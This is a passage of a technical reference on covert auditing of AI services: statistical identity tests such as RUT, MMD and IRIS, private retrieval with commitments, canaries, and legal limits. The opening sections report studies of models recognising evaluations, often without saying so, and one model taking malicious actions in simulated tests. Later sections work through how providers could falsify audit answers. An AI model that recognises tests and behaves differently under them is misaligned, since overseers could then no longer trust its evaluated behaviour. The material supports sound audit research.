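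Signs of awareness were much rarer when the material was more realistic. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra also had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had expressed awareness, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

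These figures cover only what a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues, who report these numbers, conclude that a falling rate of mentions could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped commenting on them. Anthropic likewise describes evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and not always verbalised.

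*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one (AUROC). Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

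Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on details that have little to do with testing. In one experiment, all six models rated transcripts of real use most convincing when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

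Examining a model's internal activity might reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express, but the methods are not yet dependable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six openly available models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a set of test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely than others to produce outputs that did.

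Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. The symbol was also an imperfect label. When they told the model that it belonged to the fictional model family with this habit, it printed the symbol in 99.7% of answers to the MMLU exam, 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and about 15% of answers to real users' messages.

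It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on openly available models in which inserting or removing expressed awareness had at most small effects on the answers. In the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and still took malicious actions in some runs. The institute doesn't yet know how far the suspicion influenced those actions. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but an auditor can't use it to correct the result by a known amount.

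### How long the secret must last

Some information needs to stay hidden only until the provider has fixed its answers. In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the provider answers every item in C and gives the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that exposes any later change to those answers. After that, learning which items are in S can't help the provider pass the current audit.

An auditor posing as a customer needs to stay hidden for longer. The provider must not recognise the account while the auditor is collecting answers, and the auditor may want to use it again to repeat surprising queries before publishing. Once the report is out, the auditor should assume that neither the account nor its questions can be used in another hidden audit.

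An auditor who wants to reuse a test has to keep its contents secret indefinitely. The prompts in the Gemini pilot came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and a single leak into training data could permanently end that status. Encrypted copies are also a risk, because a provider could store them and read them later if the key leaked or someone broke the encryption.

Keeping the exact questions secret may not be enough. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on information about how evaluations work may score as safer, even when they don't mention being evaluated. An auditor that publishes a detailed account of its methods could therefore affect future results without revealing any queries. But other researchers need such an account to judge the work.

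Binding must hold while the auditor collects the answers and for as long as anyone relies on the result. If the provider replaces the model a week after the audit, the result no longer describes what users get, even if the queries are still secret.

### What each route offers

Auditors can achieve these properties in four main ways: queries that look like ordinary use, private information retrieval (a way to fetch a database item without showing the server which one), secure enclaves, and computation on encrypted queries. Godinot and colleagues consider encrypted computation stronger than their own retrieval protocol because it needs no shared candidate set, but restrictive in practice because of how much computation and communication it requires. Only ordinary-looking queries also make it harder for the model itself to recognise a test.

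| | Ordinary-looking queries | Private retrieval | Secure enclave | Encrypted computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content privacy | No: the provider can read everything | No: the provider reads all of C | Yes, if the hardware and the approved software are sound | Yes, if the encryption is sound |
| Selection privacy | Only until the provider identifies the account | Yes | Yes, if query sizes reveal nothing | Yes, if query sizes reveal nothing |
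| Audit indistinguishability | Yes, as far as the imitation succeeds | No: the provider knows about the audit | Only if ordinary users also send queries this way | Only if ordinary users also send queries this way |
| Binding to the deployed system | Partly: the provider has no cue for special treatment, but the auditor may reach a different version | No: the commitment fixes the answers, whatever produced them | Partly: it can show which software ran, but not that users get the same | Not without further proof of which model ran and that users get it |

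## Sending queries that look like ordinary use

A covert auditor tries to make its queries look like ordinary use. The provider can still read every query, but if it cannot tell which ones are the auditor's, it has to answer them as it answers everyone else's. The auditor draws prompts from real user traffic, sends each one once, and spreads them over time and over accounts that share no payment card or network address. It also chooses a statistic that works under these limits.

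If five accounts each send one query a day, an audit of 100 queries takes 20 days, and there is little in the volume or timing of the queries for the provider to notice. But if the provider updates its model on day ten, the auditor ends up with answers from two different systems. This risk limits how slowly the auditor can send its queries.

Choosing a statistic is harder because many tests require sending the same prompt repeatedly. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT), developed by Zhu and colleagues, uses a single answer per prompt. It checks whether a service runs the open model it advertises or a substitute, such as a quantized copy.

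### One rank by hand

RUT needs a trusted copy of the advertised model on the auditor's own machines. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider, gets one answer, and scores it with the trusted copy. At each position in the answer, the copy ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least probable, starting at 1. The score, which Zhu and colleagues call the log-rank, is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens.

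Take an answer of four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2. Its score is

(0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.45

A low score means that the answer mostly follows the trusted copy's favourite choices. The auditor then has the trusted copy answer the same prompt m times, scores those answers in the same way, and finds where the provider's answer falls among them:

r = (number of trusted scores below the provider's + U × number equal to it) / m

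U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, which are common when answers are short. If m is 10, six trusted scores are lower, one is equal and U comes out at 0.4, then

r = (6 + 0.4 × 1) / 10 = 0.64

This single rank provides almost no information. If the provider's answer came from the genuine model, it is another draw from the same distribution as the other answers and is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens to which the genuine model assigns low probability will push the ranks towards 1.

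The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread. The auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − the i-th rank)²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.64 and 0.90 are close to these and give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.64, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 give 0.55. The large-sample threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.46, so the second set would count as evidence of a different model.

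Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and set m at 100, which required 100 paid queries and 10,000 answers generated by the auditor. They chose the log-rank over four other scores because it best separated genuine models from altered ones. The log-rank still reduces each answer to one number, so a substitute model would pass if its answers happened to have the same distribution of scores.

### Model equality testing

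Gao, Liang and Guestrin's earlier test, model equality testing, compares two collections of answers directly. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the provider's answers (A) and the trusted copy's answers (B) come from the same model, an answer from A should resemble those in B about as much as it resembles the others in A. The squared discrepancy is

(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

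The test measures similarity character by character. To decide whether a discrepancy is large, the auditor shuffles the labels A and B many times and checks how often chance alone produces one at least as large.

The published MMD test requires several answers to each prompt, and Zhu and colleagues object that it also relies on a special, recognisable set of prompts. The test can be run without special prompts, and Zhu and colleagues used ordinary user prompts in their own comparison. However, they sent each of ten prompts ten times, which few customers do.

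*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11 whose answers differed from the reference.

### Detecting quantized and mixed substitutes

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replace a share of their answers, from none to all, with those of a substitute. They gave both tests 100 queries to the provider and scored each by its probability of detection, averaged over all those shares. A perfect test would score close to 1, while one that ignored the data and raised the alarm 5% of the time would score 0.05.

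| Substitute | RUT | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Genuine model with a hidden jailbreaking instruction | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

RUT does better than the other test on most of the substitutes that either can detect, though for Llama the difference is small. Neither test reliably detects the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, which store the model at higher precision than the 4-bit copies and behave more like the original. A provider could use these 8-bit copies for all its traffic and expect to pass an audit of this size.

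The averages also suggest how much mixing a provider could do without being caught. If detection jumped from 5% to 100% at a single point, a score of 0.642 would mean the jump came when the substitute supplied about 38% of the answers. A provider serving only the 4-bit Llama copy would then have to recognise about three in five of the audit queries to escape detection. These figures are approximate because detection actually rises more gradually.

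RUT's score also depends on the subject of the prompts. For the 4-bit Gemma copy, it was 0.392 on general conversation, 0.297 on mathematics and 0.136 on programming tasks. An auditor who imitates the traffic of a coding service may therefore need many more queries.

Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on commercial services. RUT flagged Llama 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. As a control, they ran the genuine models on different hardware, and RUT flagged them in 6 to 9% of trials. It flagged Gemma at Nebius in 31% of trials, below the 50% that they treat as a significant difference.

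The MMD test flagged Mistral at Hugging Face every time, while RUT flagged it only 19% of the time. The gap came from a missing space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD rate dropped to 21%.

### Hidden instructions and false alarms

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model, for instance by adding its own instructions to every request. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects identity checks. They added each of three instructions to five open models without changing the weights: a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service briefing of about 50 tokens. Any alarm in these 15 cases was false, because the model had not changed.

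The MMD test raised ten false alarms and RUT raised eight. The blank space alone triggered the MMD test for three of the five models. RUT was less sensitive to the short additions, but the customer-service briefing triggered it for all five. Miao and colleagues also found that small configuration changes could trigger their fingerprint test for some models.

These additions are common. Wang and colleagues examined the token counts reported by 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes queries to many hosts, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. Some of those services were adding hidden instructions. When RUT rejects a service, a covert auditor learns that the service behaves differently from a bare copy of the model. Published test results for the model may therefore not apply to the service, but the rejection doesn't show that the provider is running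 a cheaper model.

Wang and colleagues propose a test that is less sensitive to such instructions. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three different email programs, and records which one the model chooses. The test raised one false alarm in the same 15 cases. On nine live services, it rejected two, while RUT rejected seven and the MMD test eight, but nobody outside the companies that run those services knows which verdicts were right.

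The requests are plausible for a service that runs software agents, but a full audit repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times. The audit also depends on keeping the tasks secret. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one on 48 tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 others that it had not seen in training.

### Asking for random numbers

IRIS, a method from July 2026, uses far fewer queries, but they are much odder. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a model for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones. Language models are bad at this, and their errors differ from model to model. For example, one may favour certain digits, while another may switch too often between 0 and 1. A classifier trained on labelled answers learns these patterns.

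With 17 models available through OpenRouter, eight requests for eight random digits were enough to separate the advertised model from a substitute almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99). Mixtures were harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues built streams in which a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, and checked each stream with 80 queries. Of 272 model pairs, 218 differed enough to qualify; the other 54 were mostly close relatives, or involved an advertised model whose answers had no distinctive pattern. IRIS detected 85% of the mixed streams from the qualifying pairs and flagged 1.7% of honest streams. When the substitute supplied only 10% of the answers, detection fell to 30%.

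The method relies on "tells", answers that would be unusual for the genuine model. Suppose a substitute supplies a share ε of the answers and a share q of its answers are tells. If the genuine model never produced any, the chance of seeing at least one tell would reach 1 − δ after about

ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

queries. In one experiment, a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model produced tells 42% of the time. If that copy supplied a tenth of the answers, a 95% chance of detection would take

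ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 72 queries

Halving the substitute's share would only double the number of queries needed. But the genuine model occasionally produces unusual answers, and the auditor has to show that these are rare enough. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, to keep false alarms at 5%, 1,000 trusted answers are enough for an audit of at most 16 queries, 3,000 for 50, and 10,000 for 166. The test they used on the commercial models instead checks whether tells appear more often than they normally do in the genuine model's answers. That test is easier to calibrate, but halving the substitute's share roughly quadruples the queries it needs.

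Zhang and colleagues also report that, with a fifth of the answers replaced and 32 queries, IRIS reached an AUROC of 0.995 and RUT only 0.631. However, they ran both methods on IRIS's own request for random bits. RUT is meant for ordinary prompts, so the comparison is little help in choosing a method when an auditor's queries have to blend in.

### Looking at the results early

Covert auditors have a particular reason to check their results as they go, because the provider may close their account halfway through, and once they have clear evidence they will want to stop before anyone notices. But an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data. An auditor who checks after every answer and stops at the first significant result has many more chances of getting a false positive.

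In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) measured this problem with two of IRIS's prompts. They mixed real answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a smaller one in known proportions, then estimated the smaller model's share after each new answer. Their version of IRIS's interval was supposed to miss the true share at most 10% of the time, but with continuous checking it missed more often than that.

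Their own method keeps a running score against every possible share, including zero. After each answer, the auditor simulates K answers that would be typical if that share were correct. A scoring function, fixed in advance, gives each answer a number that tends to be higher when a different share is more likely. The auditor then multiplies the running score by

(K + 1) × (real answer's number) / (real answer's number + sum of the simulated answers' numbers)

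Suppose K is 10, the real answer gets a value of 3, and the simulated answers' values add up to 12. The factor is then 11 × 3 / 15 = 2.2. When the assumed share is correct, the real answer is interchangeable with the simulated ones and the factor averages 1. The running score then has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10, however long the audit lasts. The auditor can rule out a share as soon as its score reaches 10, which would take three factors of 2.2 (2.2³ ≈ 10.6).

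This makes it safe to stop at any time. It does not help if the provider recognises the queries, because the calculation assumes that each answer has the same chance of coming from the substitute.

### Has anyone tried to spot these queries?

Zhu and colleagues say RUT's design makes it robust to adversarial providers, but they did not train a detector to look for its queries, and they acknowledge that they have not tested it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could identify prompts on which the substitute would get unusual scores and use the genuine model to answer them for every user, so it would not need to detect the auditor.

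Some details of the experiments could also reveal an auditor. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider can download it and look for exact matches, just as it can with a benchmark. An auditor would do better with unpublished prompts from willing users. The experiments also limited every answer to 30 tokens. A hundred requests with that limit would be conspicuous, though the auditor could ask for full answers and cut them to 30 tokens afterwards.

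Zhang and colleagues tested whether IRIS's requests are recognisable. A simple text classifier flagged all 13 plain requests for random output. It also flagged three of four reworded ones, missing only a request for a nonce, a one-time code used in security protocols. A second filter examined the answers. It flagged most bare strings of zeros and ones, but no answers in which the auditor had asked for the same bits inside a line of a device log. Eight queries still identified each of five commercial models under every disguise.

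Each filter missed a different disguise, so a provider might catch more queries by running both. It could also ask a language model whether a request calls for random output. Zhang and colleagues consider the main unsolved threat to be a provider that recognises a request's purpose however it is worded.

A convincing test of any covert method would apply the earlier indistinguishability game to whole account histories. Outsiders would find this difficult because providers hold the customer histories. The claim that natural prompts blend in is plausible, but for now it rests mainly on argument.

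### Harms that ordinary prompts miss

Natural prompts work for checking a model's identity because substituting another model affects answers on every subject. They are much less useful for finding rare harms. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 concerns making a weapon, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt, and about a million to collect 100.

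The auditor therefore has to write risky prompts, which attract attention. It could hide them among ordinary ones, but keeping risky queries to one in 50 would take 4,900 ordinary queries for every 100 risky ones. That may keep the account as a whole from looking suspicious, but it doesn't help against a filter that examines each query separately. If the filter treats every customer who asks such a question the same way, the audit remains fair, as the earlier bias calculation showed.

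RUT is also limited because it needs the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, which in practice restricts it to models with published weights. Miao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues avoid this limit when they audit resellers by using the developer's official service as the reference. This does not work when the auditor is auditing the developer. An auditor measuring conduct, such as how often a chatbot gives prohibited advice, does not need a reference because it only has to count outcomes.

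### Official interfaces and scraped answers

An auditor can also use covert queries to check a declared audit. It sends one set of questions through the official interface, where the provider knows about the audit, and a similar set through the public website or app, where it can scrape the answers (collect them automatically from the pages). If the provider improves only the official answers, the two sets of answers will differ.

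Detecting a modest difference takes many queries. Suppose 4% of the official answers break a rule, compared with 8% of the scraped ones. With 100 answers from each source, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 from each, it is about 2.4.

It is harder to decide how closely the two sources should agree. An app may add instructions, search the web or adapt to the user's history, and the missing space at Hugging Face shows that a trivial formatting difference can look like a different model. In *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (2023), Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an auditor who knows how closely the sources should agree can use scraping to expose manipulation, and may not even need the official interface. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to rely on the official interface and has no defence against manipulated answers.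 Because scraping is usually slower, they also look for ways to take most of the data from the official interface and scrape just enough to keep a good chance of catching manipulation.

### Accounts, terms of service and safe harbours

Covert testing often conflicts with a provider's rules. Terms of service commonly require accurate account details, and some restrict automated collection or multiple accounts. Identity checks also make it harder to open several unconnected accounts. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to respect terms of service and rate limits, which may rule out part of the covert procedure.

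Researchers in the United States have worried that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, but that risk has fallen. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles, a federal district court concluded that merely violating a site's terms does not break that law. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against their terms would not by itself justify federal charges.

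These decisions concern criminal liability under one statute. A company may still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's accounts, and other countries have different rules. Regulators may have statutory powers that academics lack, but a power to demand information does not necessarily include permission to pose as a customer.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the accounts used for that research, and independent institutions would help decide who qualifies.

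The second promise is hard to combine with secrecy. A company can exempt an account from suspension only if it knows which account to exempt, and it could then treat that account differently. The auditor could instead register its accounts with an independent body, which would reveal them only if the company suspended one or after the audit ended. The company would have to agree beforehand to restore any account on the list. A suspension would still interrupt the audit, and once the body named the account, the auditor could no longer use it for covert queries.

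## Retrieving answers without showing which ones were chosen

An auditor who cannot pass as a customer can still hide which answers they use. In the retrieval protocol mentioned earlier, the provider answers a long list of queries, and the auditor reads only some of the answers without revealing which.

Godinot and colleagues call their protocol R²esPIR. It relies on private information retrieval (PIR), in which the auditor encrypts its selection.

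### An encrypted selection

Suppose the provider holds five answers, each 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal, and the auditor wants the third. Instead of asking for it, the auditor sends five encrypted numbers:

enc(0), enc(0), enc(1), enc(0), enc(0)

The encryption is randomised, so the provider can't tell which of the five contains the 1. It also lets the provider do some arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results. The zeros remove the other four answers, which leaves an encryption of the third answer that only the auditor can decrypt.

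The provider has to process every answer each time the auditor retrieves one. The Ethereum Foundation's *A Sharded PIR Design* explains that skipping a record would reveal to the server that the client did not want it.

An example with small numbers illustrates how such encryption can work. There are three answers, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the second. Only the last three digits of every result are kept. Both sides know three random numbers, 137, 402 and 815, and the auditor has a secret number, 23. To encrypt a 0, the auditor multiplies one of these public numbers by the secret and adds a small random error. To encrypt a 1, it also adds 500.

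137 × 23 + 2 → 153

402 × 23 − 1 + 500 → 745

815 × 23 + 3 → 748

The provider's first two answers are 1, so it adds the first two encrypted numbers and returns 898. It has also sent the auditor the matching sum of public numbers, 137 + 402 = 539. The auditor computes 539 × 23, keeps the last three digits, 397, and subtracts them from 898. The result, 501, is close to 500, so the second answer is 1. If that answer had been 0, the result would have been 2.

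Without the random errors, the provider could find the secret by simple algebra. A real system uses a list of about a thousand secret numbers. *One Server for the Price of Two* (2022), by Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, introduced SimplePIR, a scheme of this kind that can search about 10 gigabytes of data per second on one processor core. Its security depends on the learning-with-errors assumption, which is roughly that nobody can recover the secret from many such noisy sums in a realistic amount of time.

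SimplePIR also arranges the database as a grid. The auditor sends encrypted numbers that select a column, and the provider applies them to every row. The auditor gets back the whole column, still encrypted, and keeps the entry it wants. For a million answers in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the auditor sends only 1,000 encrypted numbers per retrieval.

### Holding the provider to its answers

Basic PIR hides the auditor's choice even from a malicious server, but *SimplePIR* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) guarantees correct results only if the server is honest. A dishonest provider could change its answers between retrievals. It could also mount a selective-failure attack, corrupting a single answer and waiting to see whether the auditor complains. A complaint would show that the auditor had chosen that answer.

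*VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) adds protection against both. The provider first commits to the database by sending a digest of it. In the small example above, the digest is 539. In a real system, finding a second valid database with the same digest would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The auditor then picks a random set of rows and uses encryption to get their sum from the provider without revealing which rows it picked. When the provider responds to a query with one encrypted result per row, the auditor adds up the results for its secret rows. The total must match what the auditor gets by applying the same query to the summed row. An altered response passes this check at most half the time, and fewer than one in a trillion would pass 40 such checks. The auditor can reuse the checks for every retrieval until one fails. It then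 has to prepare new ones because the failure may have revealed something about the secret rows.

### The R²esPIR protocol

Godinot and colleagues apply VeriSimplePIR to an audit as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set C.
2. The provider runs its model on every item in C and stores the answers, or labels.
3. The provider sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those labels.
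4. The auditor draws the audit set S at random from C and privately retrieves the labels for it.
5. The auditor computes the gap on S and compares it with the tolerance.

The provider does not have to change its model or how the model runs. Retrieval also adds little overhead. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Size of database | Time per retrieval | Data exchanged per retrieval |
|---|---|---|
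| 128 KiB | 1.1 milliseconds | 8.2 KiB |
| 128 MiB | 28 milliseconds | 290 KiB |
| 1 GiB | 117 milliseconds | 855 KiB |
| 8 GiB | 3.6 seconds | 2.4 MiB |

A yes-or-no label takes one bit, so even the smallest of these databases can hold about a million labels. 400 retrievals from it take less than half a second. The largest database could hold about four million written answers of 2 KiB each.

These times exclude preparation, which De Castro and Lee report takes about 200 seconds on one core for an 8 GB database. The client also has to store roughly 800 MB while it makes its retrievals. For an ordinary fairness audit, the main extra work is probably the labelling, because the provider has to run its model on all of C instead of just S.

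The audit measures the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The gap on S estimates the gap on C because the auditor samples at random. Whether the gap on C matches the gap among real applicants depends on how the two sides chose C.

Demographic parity ignores whether applicants qualify. A related measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, such as borrowers who would repay. Godinot and colleagues extend their analysis to equal opportunity, but the auditor needs to know the true outcomes to measure it. Equal opportunity also uses fewer cases, so each false answer changes the measured gap more.

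### Two false answers or 220

A provider that knows S can pass with very few false answers: as calculated earlier, the excess over the tolerance times the size of the smaller group in S. To catch this, the auditor can include canaries, queries whose true answers it already knows. If the provider falsifies m of the n answers without knowing which queries are canaries, each canary has a chance of m/n of receiving a false answer. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognise a given canary. With k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

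1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Suppose an audit set of 400 and a candidate set of 2,000 are each split equally between the two groups. The gap is 0.01 above the tolerance, there are five canaries, and q = 0.8. A provider that knows S needs 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers to bring the gap down to the tolerance, and the auditor has a 2% chance of catching it.

When S is secret, the provider has to falsify answers across C and allow for an unlucky sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

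(gap on C − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

well-chosen answers, where n and N are now the sizes of the smaller group in S and in C. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root comes to 0.209. The provider then falsifies (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or 220 after rounding up, and the auditor's chance of catching it rises to 37%.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that hiding S forces a dishonest provider to falsify many more answers. However, their theorem shows only that 220 false answers are enough, so the provider may need fewer. The square root comes from an inequality that holds for any approval rates, so it allows for much more sampling error than usually occurs. A tighter version in their appendix gives 198.

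A more realistic figure comes from the normal approximation; this estimate and the ones that follow from it are this reference's own. If about half of each group gets approved, the gap on S varies around the gap on C with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The factor of 0.8 accounts for the auditor reading a fifth of C without repeating any item. For a 95% chance of passing, the provider must reduce the gap on C to about 0.074, or 1.645 standard deviations, below the tolerance. That takes (0.01 + 0.074) × 1,000, or about 84 false answers. Other approval rates would generally require fewer false answers, because sampling error is largest when the rate is one half.

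| What the provider does | False answers | Share of the set | Chance of passing | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows S and hides the excess | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | Certain, unless caught | 2% |
| Doesn't know S, answers honestly | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Doesn't know S, brings C to the tolerance | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2% |
| Doesn't know S, aims for 95% (normal approximation) | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 95% | 16% |
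| Doesn't know S, follows the tighter bound | 198 of 2,000 | 9.9% | At least 95% | 34% |
| Doesn't know S, follows the main theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | At least 95% | 37% |

The chances of passing do not account for the canaries, and they assume a tolerance wide enough for the provider to aim that far below it. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, a provider that closed the gap on C completely would still pass only about 74% of the time.

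With 10 false answers, the provider has a 50% chance of passing and falsifies the same share of answers as the provider that knew S, so the auditor is no more likely to catch it. The 74 additional false answers protect the provider against sampling error. An honest provider faces the same error and would need a real gap 0.074 below the tolerance to pass 95% of the time. An audit of 400 queries is too small to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably, and a provider that exceeds the limit by that much passes 41% of the time without falsifying any answers.

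Keeping the selection secret therefore helps mainly when the provider needs to be nearly sure of passing and the excess it has to hide is small. If the excess were 0.1 instead of 0.01, a provider that knew S would falsify 5% of its answers, and one that did not know S would falsify about 8.7% to have a 95% chance of passing.

Making C larger hardly changes these shares. In the worked case, the provider would have to falsify 4.2% of the labels for a 95% chance of passing when C has 2,000 items, and only about 4.6% even if C were unlimited. The canary formula depends only on the share. A larger C does require more false answers, which Godinot and colleagues count as a burden on the provider, but a short program can falsify 84 stored labels as easily as two.

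### Where the twofold gain comes from

Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS records on reoffending, and HateDay, which contains tweets labelled for hate speech. They set each tolerance at half the model's true gap and had the simulated provider aim for an 80% chance of passing. Hiding S often about doubled the chance of detection, though for race in the COMPAS data, with 50 canaries, it rose from 68% to 90%.

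Recalculating their published table suggests a reason for the doubling. In all seven combinations of dataset and protected group, the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance. For race in COMPAS, the margin is 0.113 and the tolerance is 0.082. The provider would therefore have to bring the gap below zero to meet the theorem's condition, which is impossible. Godinot and colleagues say this happens in some configurations, and that in those cases they report the number of false answers needed to close the gap on C completely. Multiplying the full gap by the size of the smaller group in C reproduces all seven published counts, allowing for rounding.

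The comparison is therefore between a provider that hides half its gap on S and one that hides its whole gap on C. The smaller group makes up the same share of both sets, so the second provider falsifies twice as large a share of its answers. The factor is two because the tolerance is half the gap. If the tolerance were three quarters of the gap, the factor would be four.

A provider aiming for 80% would need fewer false answers. For race in COMPAS, the normal approximation gives at most about 94, compared with the published 156. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection would then be about 75%, which is seven percentage points higher than in the ordinary audit rather than 22.

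The method is least effective when one group is small. In HateDay, the smaller language group makes up about 8% of C, and even by the published figures, 50 canaries have less than a 3% chance of detecting the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling so that neither group is very small in S.

They also suggest making the provider label the smaller group first, so that it might have to do any remaining falsification in the larger group, where each false answer has less effect. With groups of 200 and 1,800, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two false answers in the smaller group or 18 in the larger. But a provider that has already seen all of C can work this out and falsify the two answers at the start. Revealing C in stages might prevent this, although Godinot and colleagues warn that the order of the stages could give the provider useful information.

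### Where canary answers come from

The detection figures above depend on the auditor knowing how the deployed system answers each canary. Godinot and colleagues propose two sources for these answers, crowdsourced labels and the provider's public interface.

Crowdsourcing gives the answer that people consider correct, which may differ from the model's answer. The COMPAS model in the experiments was correct about 67% of the time. An auditor who used five canaries and treated every disagreement with the correct answer as manipulation would falsely accuse an honest provider of this model about 86% of the time. For the credit card models, which were about 82% accurate, the auditor would do so 63% of the time.

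The auditor therefore needs answers that the deployed system gave to someone else, or to the auditor posing as someone else. This brings back the problems of covert access, including suspicious accounts and terms of service. Timing also matters, because if the auditor collects its canaries after the provider has seen C, the provider can look up each incoming query in C and return the falsified label. It could also add those labels to the deployed system as a list of exceptions, so that any customer who sent exactly the same input would get the same false answer.

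Collecting the canaries beforehand avoids this but leaves a record in the provider's logs. Once the provider receives C, it can search those logs for items already submitted. If C consists of invented or public cases, the few that appear in the logs are probably the canaries. The provider can answer those honestly and falsify its answers to others, which would bring q close to zero.

Real applicants could provide better canaries. If C comes from the lender's own past applications, every item is already in the logs and none stands out. Some applicants might give the auditor their decision letters, and the lender would not know which ones had. The auditor would still have to check that the lender hadn't updated its model since those decisions. Chatbots are harder to check because they can give different answers to the same question even when the provider is honest, so one mismatch proves little.

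The auditor can also choose its canaries more carefully. To narrow a gap that favours men, a provider has to turn some men's approvals into refusals or some women's refusals into approvals, since any other false answer would widen the gap. If half of each group gets approved, only half of C is worth falsifying, so canaries drawn evenly from the approved men and the refused women are twice as likely to receive false answers. In the worked case with 84 false answers, this would raise the chance of detection from 16% to about 29% without any extra canaries.

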